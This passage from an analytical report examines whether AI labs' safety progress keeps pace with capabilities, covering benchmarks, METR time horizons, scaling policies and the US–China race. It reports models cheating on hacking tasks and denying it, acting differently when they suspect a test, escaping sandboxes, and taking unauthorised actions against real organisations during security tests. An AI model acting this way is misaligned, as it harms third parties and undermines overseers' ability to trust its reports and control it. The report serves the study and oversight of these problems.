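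Even two measures of the same property can differ in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy on a language test, while another measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. They differ because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another is always 95 per cent confident and is right 95 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, for which lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.0475, so the second model seems five times better calibrated.

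### What this means for a lab's claims

A safety property that improves with capability still benefits users, for example when a model repeats fewer falsehoods. But the improvement would have come with the next large model anyway. In the formula used earlier for OpenAI's ratio, *a* + *d*/*c*, the improvement is part of *a*, the safety that capability work brings with it, so it isn't evidence that separate safety work, *d*, has grown.

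Suppose a lab's new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 70, but models of its capability typically score 78. Safety research accounts for at most 2 of the 10 points. Now suppose the model's score for resisting sycophancy falls from 70 to 68, when other models' results suggest it would fall to 62. The lab has probably done good safety work, even though its model has become slightly more sycophantic. A lab that judged its safety work only by raw scores would have reason to publicize the first result and withhold the second.

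Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a model's performance on one half of a bias test as a safety result. That half had a correlation of 76.8 per cent with capability, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and it left out some areas, such as hidden backdoors and transparency, because they had no established benchmarks. The correlations also depend on how developers had trained their models. If companies had trained their largest models hardest to resist jailbreaks, resistance would have seemed to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, but correlations among existing chatbots can't establish that for future systems. They are right on the narrower point that a lab claiming safety progress should show how much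 of it a bigger model would have delivered anyway.

### How fast capabilities have grown

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models' horizon was then about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. Public models' horizons reach up to 27 hours on the newest tasks with checkable answers. Before 2024, horizons grew only about threefold a year, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

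Hours are easier to interpret than points on a benchmark, but they don't fully answer Lewis's objection, because going from one hour to two may be a smaller or larger step than going from 20 to 40. The tasks also favour what AI does best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but real work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

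Progress is still fast by other measures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal company information, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR probably attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This makes it harder for outsiders to check the capabilities side of the comparison with safety.

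The uneven gains could work against safety. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing such tests is a large part of safety research. Capabilities research needs judgement too, but much of it is code whose results a computer can score. If AI speeds up that kind of work first, a lab that gives all its researchers the same AI tools will lower its ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress without deciding to.

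### What the newest models do

The best evidence of safety progress in 2026 is that the result of Anthropic's sandbox test fell from 39 per cent with Mythos 5 to 3.1 per cent with Mythos 5.2. The newer model is more capable, and a model that is better at hacking should find it easier to get out of a weak sandbox. Greater capability is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, unless the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

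The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also reported progress on safeguards against misuse. In December 2025, the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described how long AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. Between model generations, that time rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. METR's horizons, also measured in human time, rose only tenfold, but the two figures do not show that safety is outpacing capabilities, because AISI measured the work needed to defeat a safeguard and METR measured the work a model can do. Attackers may also use AI to save time, and AISI's experts still found a way past every system they tested.

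Other results were less encouraging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 appeared in September, between the releases of the two models in the sandbox comparison. It reports that Mythos 5.1 had stronger hacking abilities than any earlier Anthropic model but mixed results on harmlessness compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz calls such ratings "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees with this one. In July, AISI reported that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

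Incidents avoid some of the problems of test scores because they involve real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, but in most of those transcripts Claude may have had no opportunity to do comparable damage. A hacking test by AISI provides a more useful denominator. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, with the model's usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent.

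Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had described both model faults in earlier system cards. Its safety research had therefore identified these faults, but its models became capable of causing real harm before the company had fixed them.

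### When models suspect a test

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). If more capable models are better at spotting tests, their scores for good behaviour may rise with capability even where their ordinary behaviour doesn't improve, which would raise again the problem that Ren and colleagues identified.

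Anthropic looks for signs of evaluation awareness inside its models. In its audits, this awareness seemed to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much the awareness changes a model's behaviour, or in which direction.

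A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement suspicion of being tested could explain. In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If Mythos 5 suspected one a third of the time, its 39 per cent rate in the sandbox would then mean that it misbehaved in 58.5 per cent of the scenarios it took to be real. If Mythos 5.2 were equally bad but suspected a test 43 per cent of the time, its overall rate would be 33 per cent, so an increase in suspicion on that scale can't explain a fall to 3.1 per cent. But when AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. With that figure, the overall rate would be 2.3 per cent, and suspicion could explain the whole improvement.

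The lower figure is probably closer to the relevant one, because it counts only cases where awareness affected a choice, and a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on it. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but how much is unknown, because the two figures come from different tests and neither was the sandbox test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that the models may be more aware of tests than Anthropic believes.

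If tests become less reliable, labs will depend more on monitoring models in use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this is getting harder too. They tracked the properties of frontier models that allow overseers to catch bad behaviour, and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A model can become better behaved while becoming harder to oversee, which makes the improvement in its behaviour harder to confirm.

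### What would settle the question

The evidence doesn't show that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has risen, as OpenAI wanted. Some kinds of bad behaviour have become much rarer in Anthropic's tests, and some safeguards take far longer to break. But capabilities have grown faster than before, and the methods for checking safety have weakened. Most of the detailed evidence is also about Anthropic rather than OpenAI. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, AISI says this gap "is growing fast". It doesn't quantify this claim, and gives it as a reason for its own research programme, but it is better placed than most to judge because it tests several companies' models.

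It would be easier to tell whether safety has kept up with capabilities if outsiders ran the same safety tests on every new model. The tests would be chosen in advance, with preference for those on which scores don't improve with capability. The outsiders would report how far each result differs from what would be expected given the model's capabilities. They would also need to compare how a model behaves when it treats a situation as a possible test with how it behaves when it doesn't, and to count real incidents relative to the number of opportunities to cause one.

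Expressing safety progress as a ratio to capabilities requires measuring both in the same unit, and the time a task takes a person is a plausible candidate. Evaluators could estimate the longest task a model can complete and the longest task on which overseers would still catch, say, 99 per cent of serious misbehaviour. Suppose the model can complete tasks of 27 hours and overseers can manage tasks of 9 hours, a ratio of 0.33. After a year of tenfold growth, the model can complete tasks of 270 hours. If overseers can then manage 45 hours, oversight has improved fivefold, and a lab could truthfully report its best year ever for safety, but the ratio has halved to 0.17.

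## Capability thresholds as conditions for going on

A lab can also tie its conduct to safety without calculating a ratio. Under a *threshold policy*, it names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and lists the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. If a model has the ability and the safeguards aren't ready, the lab must not train it further or release it. This condition concerns levels of ability and protection, whereas OpenAI's 2023 statement about the ratio concerned rates of progress. Whether a lab may go on therefore depends on whether its safeguards are good enough for its current model, not on the size of its safety team or budget.

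Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, six months after promising such commitments in *Core views*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. This fits the Race to the Top, but governments were also pressing for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one.

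The tests have to give early warning, because a lab that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model has already built it. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or every three months. It also wanted a sixfold buffer, so passing a test was supposed to show that a model trained with six times as much effective compute would still be below the threshold. This left some margin, since the next test was due after a fourfold increase.

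In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that it hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the fixed buffer its policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also dropped the buffer from the policy because it couldn't predict with confidence how models' abilities would grow.

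### From test to decision

Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows how the process works. In the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, a model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic (2026) described what happened when its models came close:

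1. Anthropic gave the models quick tests of biological knowledge. A model that fails these is probably safe in this respect, but Anthropic's models came to pass most of them, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low.
2. Passing didn't show that the risk was high, because someone with the right answers may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic therefore supported a large laboratory trial, among other studies. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.
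3. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, without having established that any model had crossed the threshold.
4. The safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, include classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, vets users who need an exemption, and protects the model's weights against theft.

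Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold changed how Anthropic released the model and gave the company a reason to build better classifiers before it needed them. But Anthropic says the burden was reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what it would have done if the safeguards had taken another year to build.

Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it had to meet it. From 14 May 2025, the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker was more likely to jailbreak the model than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The reasoning is sensible, but a requirement constrains a company less if the company can change it just before it applies.

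### From the 2023 rule to version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause, whatever other developers did. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 (ASL-2 and ASL-3) in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it didn't yet know what such models would need.

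The missing definitions became more important as the models improved. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, but withdrew that promise in March 2025. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It replaced the policy containing these thresholds two weeks later.

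Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors and apply only to a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

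If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it must be able to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

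| Anthropic's highly capable model lacks adequate safeguards, and… | 2023 rule | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| no rival will soon have such a model | Stop | Delay while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Stop | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| a rival with such a model has weak safeguards | Stop | No promise to delay |
| the evidence about rivals is unclear | Stop | Anthropic uses its judgement |

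In a close race where some labs are less careful than others, the cases in the third and fourth rows are the likely ones. A delay in the first row also tends to be temporary, because rivals catch up while Anthropic waits. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will lead by less than a month, the delay would last less than a month. The delay clauses cover only models that speed up research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold wouldn't trigger them. In that case, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

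Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which was never in doubt. The 2023 policy was valuable because it specified the conditions under which Anthropic would have to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that one careful lab can't control the total risk. If it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

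Anthropic gave three further reasons: ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others that a threshold was important, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic decided against defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily because it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

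The last reason is the strongest, because a lab that promises to stop until it has achieved something impossible has promised to leave the industry. But many other safeguards, such as a longer laboratory trial or a more thorough search for hidden goals in a model, are only slow, and a lone lab can carry them out if it accepts falling behind. Version 3 drops the unconditional promise for both the impossible safeguards and the slow ones.

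Critics saw the old promise as central to Anthropic's claim to be different. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised it as a promise that if Anthropic believed its tools' capabilities had outrun its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". In forum discussions, others objected that the new policy's reports and outside reviews produce information but never force the company to make a costly decision. Defenders replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

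The defenders are right about the text. But a promise of this kind is useful to outsiders mainly because it ties the lab's hands, in Quek's sense, and Anthropic loosened its promise just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below the next threshold. Doing so openly was better than quietly breaking the rule, but it still fits Patell and Guest's power shift, in which a promise fails once keeping it requires a serious sacrifice.

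### What changes when a promise depends on rivals

The 2023 rule set a firm-level test, under which Anthropic had to make its own models safe enough. Version 3 moves towards a field-level test. Anthropic now argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", so a dangerous model may be acceptable if the world would be more dangerous without Anthropic.

Suppose five labs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one stops and four go on, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. If all five go on, it is 41 per cent. Under the firm-level rule, the fifth lab looks at its own 10 per cent and stops. Under the field-level rule, it may go on if its example and research make the others safer. To keep the overall risk at 34 per cent while going on, it would have to cut each rival's risk from 10 to about 7.6 per cent.

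That could be true of a very influential lab, but nobody can check it. The risk a lab adds also looks smaller the more reckless the other labs are. In this example, the fifth lab adds about 7 percentage points to the total risk, but it would add 10 if it were the only lab. All five labs can use this argument at once, and the total risk is then 41 per cent.

Anthropic has put some limits on such reasoning. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a model is safe enough. If comparisons with other developers play a major part in a decision to go on, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve it. Anthropic must then publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms,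 even if the model adds little to the total risk.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version kept two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

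The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's clause has an advantage over Anthropic's because it requires a rival's actual release, which outsiders can see, while Anthropic has to guess what its rivals will soon develop. But OpenAI's clause only allows it to loosen its safeguards. Anthropic also promises to catch up when all its rivals are more careful, and to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

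Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version, the company said that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. By early 2026, all three companies had made some of their safeguards conditional on their competitors' safeguards, so the least careful company would determine what all of them do if each waited for the others.

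In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. As Constantin reported, OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It had also failed to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do. The safeguards in a framework help only if the lab recognizes that a model is capable enough to need them.

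### Safety cases

Labs have responded to ambiguous tests partly by relying more on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases for training in September 2026. Applying safety cases to training makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, in which the damage came before any release.

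In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic defended eight claims to show that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. It argued, for instance, that the models probably lacked strong abilities they could hide, that their known faults would do little expected harm, and that severe unknown faults were very unlikely. It then argued that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. If one claim is false, others may still hold.

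A safety case can use evidence that no single test captures, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it has no pass mark, so somebody has to judge whether its argument is adequate. For now companies mostly judge their own arguments, although Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally do this. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

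### When a threshold changed a decision

The clearest case is from August 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra might be at the Critical level, paused some training and put its largest run on hold. Under the 2025 framework, a lab needs safeguards for development itself at that level, so the policy seems to have worked as intended. However, the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier and might have led to a pause even without a policy.

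Anthropic's most conspicuous act of restraint had little to do with its capability thresholds. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) relays Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months. The concern was hacking, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold. The delay is therefore some evidence of good intentions, but it isn't evidence that the policy works.

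Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets a threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach it is for the rate of progress to double, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it either observes or expects such a doubling.

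METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, which in the policy's example would be a 76-fold gain. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed.

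On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It didn't name the models or say how much acceleration it expected, and it was still "evaluating the implications". Relying on a forecast is prudent because the research behind an acceleration is already done by the time it shows up in benchmarks, but outsiders can't check the forecast.

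Under the February wording, meeting the threshold probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything. OpenAI and Google are close behind, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. After the Hugging Face break-in, it would also struggle to show that all its competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next training run, but this was a separate step, which Amodei presented as voluntary.

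Meeting the threshold does require other work, including centralised logs of all critical AI development, ambitious security projects and systematic alignment assessments. Anthropic had already finished one item, its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it achieved this for its biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. This supports Anthropic's claim that public goals push its staff to prepare, even when missing them wouldn't stop a model.

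The research threshold also raises the problem of speed again, because a model that passes every safety test for weapons and sabotage can still help build its successor faster than anyone can prepare safeguards for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic now thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with measures addressing the speed of development.

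## National security and the race with China in lab statements

Since late 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all argued that democracies should lead in AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have named China as the country to stay ahead of. National security gives a lab a reason to build frontier models whether or not safety is keeping up with capabilities. OpenAI has relied on that reason more than on safety when addressing the US government. Anthropic has usually asked for safety rules as well, but its concern about China has weakened its earlier case for holding back.

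### Nine statements

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by scaling quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Later that month, OpenAI (2024) welcomed a White House memorandum on AI and national security and wrote that democracies should keep the lead in AI. A week earlier, Lazzaro (2024) had reported that OpenAI was pitching its products to the U.S. military.

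In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best published reasoning model. Amodei responded with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that limits on chip sales to China had become even more important. In February, Google's *Responsible AI* announced new AI principles. In March, Anthropic (2025) and OpenAI answered the Trump administration's request for advice on a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed its submission.

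Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June. In between, Anthropic published *2028*, a pair of scenarios about competition with China.

| Date | Statement | Reason for being at the frontier | On slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives | Delay adversaries, but scale quickly at home |
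| 24 October 2024 | OpenAI on national security | Democracies should keep the lead, guided by freedom and human rights | Nothing, beyond careful review of security work |
| January 2025 | Amodei on DeepSeek | Stop China from gaining military dominance | Deny China millions of chips; nothing on American labs |
| 4 February 2025 | Google's revised principles | Democracies should lead; AI should support growth and national security | Nothing |
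| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic to the White House | Strengthen American "dominance and leadership" | Slow adversaries; test powerful models |
| 13 March 2025 | Lehane to the White House | Prevail over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party | Stop other countries' laws from "slowing our rate of progress" |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Others will build it anyway, and democracies must stay ahead | Substantial slowing is "fundamentally untenable"; slight moderation is possible |
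| 14 May 2026 | Anthropic, *2028* | Democracies should set the rules for AI | Slow China; nothing on slowing American labs |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | AI will be the main source of military and economic power | Let governments block releases that fail safety tests |

Most of these documents are about geopolitics, so they give an exaggerated picture of how far security has displaced safety in the companies' thinking. The companies also published threshold policies and safety research in these years. The two submissions from March 2025 allow a fairer comparison because both companies answered the same question from the same administration, a week apart.

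In its submission, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, but it also reported that its latest model had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It urged the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute, and thought developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security. A forum reader complained that Anthropic's recommendations neglected accidents. That is mostly fair, since the proposed tests concentrated on weapons and hacking, though Anthropic did suggest a study of how to keep control of highly autonomous models.

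OpenAI wanted testing to be voluntary. In return for taking part, companies would be protected from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave California's failed safety bill SB 1047 as an example. He counted 781 state AI bills that year and warned that they could undermine America's lead. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Sam Altman's many earlier appeals for regulation. The two submissions had the same audience, so the audience can't explain the difference between them.

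In January, OpenAI's economic blueprint (OpenAI, 2025) had argued against such rules by comparing them to Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every car and limited cars to four miles an hour. America avoided those restrictions and came to dominate the car industry. The comparison leaves out Sandberg's point that cars spread slowly enough for people to respond to the harm.

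### How a lead could buy time for safety

Amodei concedes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. He thinks that if democratic countries slowed down together, authoritarian ones would keep going. But he also thinks democracies could delay China by a few years by withholding chips and the machines that make them, and use that time to build powerful AI more carefully. Shared laws and industry standards would keep their own companies from losing that time by racing each other.

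Export controls resemble differential technological development because they slow one technology to leave time for another. But Bostrom wanted protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, and export controls only affect which country gets the dangerous technology first. They serve his purpose if the leading country uses the extra time to develop protective technologies.

The larger the American lead over China, the more American labs can slow down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the labs are 24 months from a dangerous system at full speed and want to have it at least six months before China does. With an eight-month lead, they can take two extra months, working at about 92 per cent of full speed. With an 18-month lead, they can take 12 extra months, working at two-thirds of full speed.

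In Anthropic's one good example of time well spent, it gave the developers of the Firefox browser early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to *2028*, the developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to exploit those flaws before anyone fixed them. But Anthropic gave the defenders that time by restricting access to a finished model, without having to slow its research.

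### The size of the lead

In January 2025 Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. Two months later Lehane wrote that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months", and thought 12 to 24 months was possible if the government acted. It wanted the government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres. It also wanted action against distillation, in which one lab trains its model on the answers of another lab's model.

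The current lead is therefore closer to the first case in the example than the second, and the labs have limited control over whether it grows. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that President Trump was easing the ban on selling advanced chips to China in January 2026. The lead also belongs to several competing companies. If Anthropic alone slowed down by six months, its American rivals would overtake it, so using the lead to slow down requires a rule that binds all the companies.

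Amodei may underestimate how much time democracies could safely take. The example assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace even if American labs slowed down. But Anthropic itself says that Chinese labs stay close partly through distillation, so they would have less to copy if the frontier advanced more slowly. They would keep going, as Amodei predicts, but probably not as fast.

### Whether anyone would spend it

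In Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is still growing. Democracies use this "breathing room" to set rules, strengthen their cyber defences and sell American AI abroad. Anthropic doesn't describe any American lab training its models more slowly, though the lead could still grow if some did. It argues that labs and governments would be under less pressure to neglect safety, which is plausible, but they would still have to choose to prioritise it.

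In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei observed that when AI companies find cheaper ways to train models, the savings "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", because intelligence is so valuable. Companies could likewise use a lead over China to train smarter models.

The security argument also makes it harder to justify giving up part of a lead for more careful testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If he is right, every month of advantage has great military value, and a government will be reluctant to give any of it up. He also suggested in 2025 that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. That gives the leader a reason to accelerate just when safety researchers would most want extra time.

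Amodei's June 2026 proposals would partly solve this problem. Independent assessors would have to test powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release. These rules could force a company to accept delays for safety. Testing at release wouldn't limit what a company trains or uses internally, though his later essays on pacing address development itself.

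### Whether the race speeds up China

Anthropic answers the objection that chip restrictions might push China to develop its own chips by saying that Beijing was investing heavily in them years before the controls began. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip company NVIDIA in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also rejects the idea that a chip shortage will make Chinese researchers inventive enough to catch up, because finding better methods takes many experiments, and experiments need chips.

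These replies are fairly convincing about chips, but a government can respond to a threat in other ways, such as spending more on AI or putting it to military use sooner. Anthropic itself quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Mythos by saying the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests an American demonstration can alarm China as ChatGPT alarmed Google.

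The strategy's stated goals add to the difficulty. Amodei wrote in 2024 of using military superiority to isolate adversaries until they gave up competing. A government that reads this has reason to fear that a lasting American lead would threaten its survival, and Patell and Guest think America would need to calm that fear. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and believes they would go better if America were far ahead. A large lead gives America more to offer, but China may also be less willing to slow down when it is in the weaker position.

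A growing lead could make Chinese labs less careful. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, falling behind seemed to make players less careful. A short game is weak evidence about how governments behave, but the result is a reason to doubt that a lead makes everyone safer.

The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. He argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race wouldn't be able to control its AGI. Amodei accepts that loss of control is a real risk but not that it is inevitable or even probable, and he sees no way to enforce a halt on China. The entente strategy is much easier to defend if Amodei is right that careful engineering can solve the problem in the time available.

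Anthropic can still point to a real difference between the current practices of American and Chinese labs. It cites findings that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These findings support preferring leading American labs to Chinese ones on misuse, but they don't show that the American labs know how to control much more powerful systems.

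### Defence contracts and the Pentagon dispute

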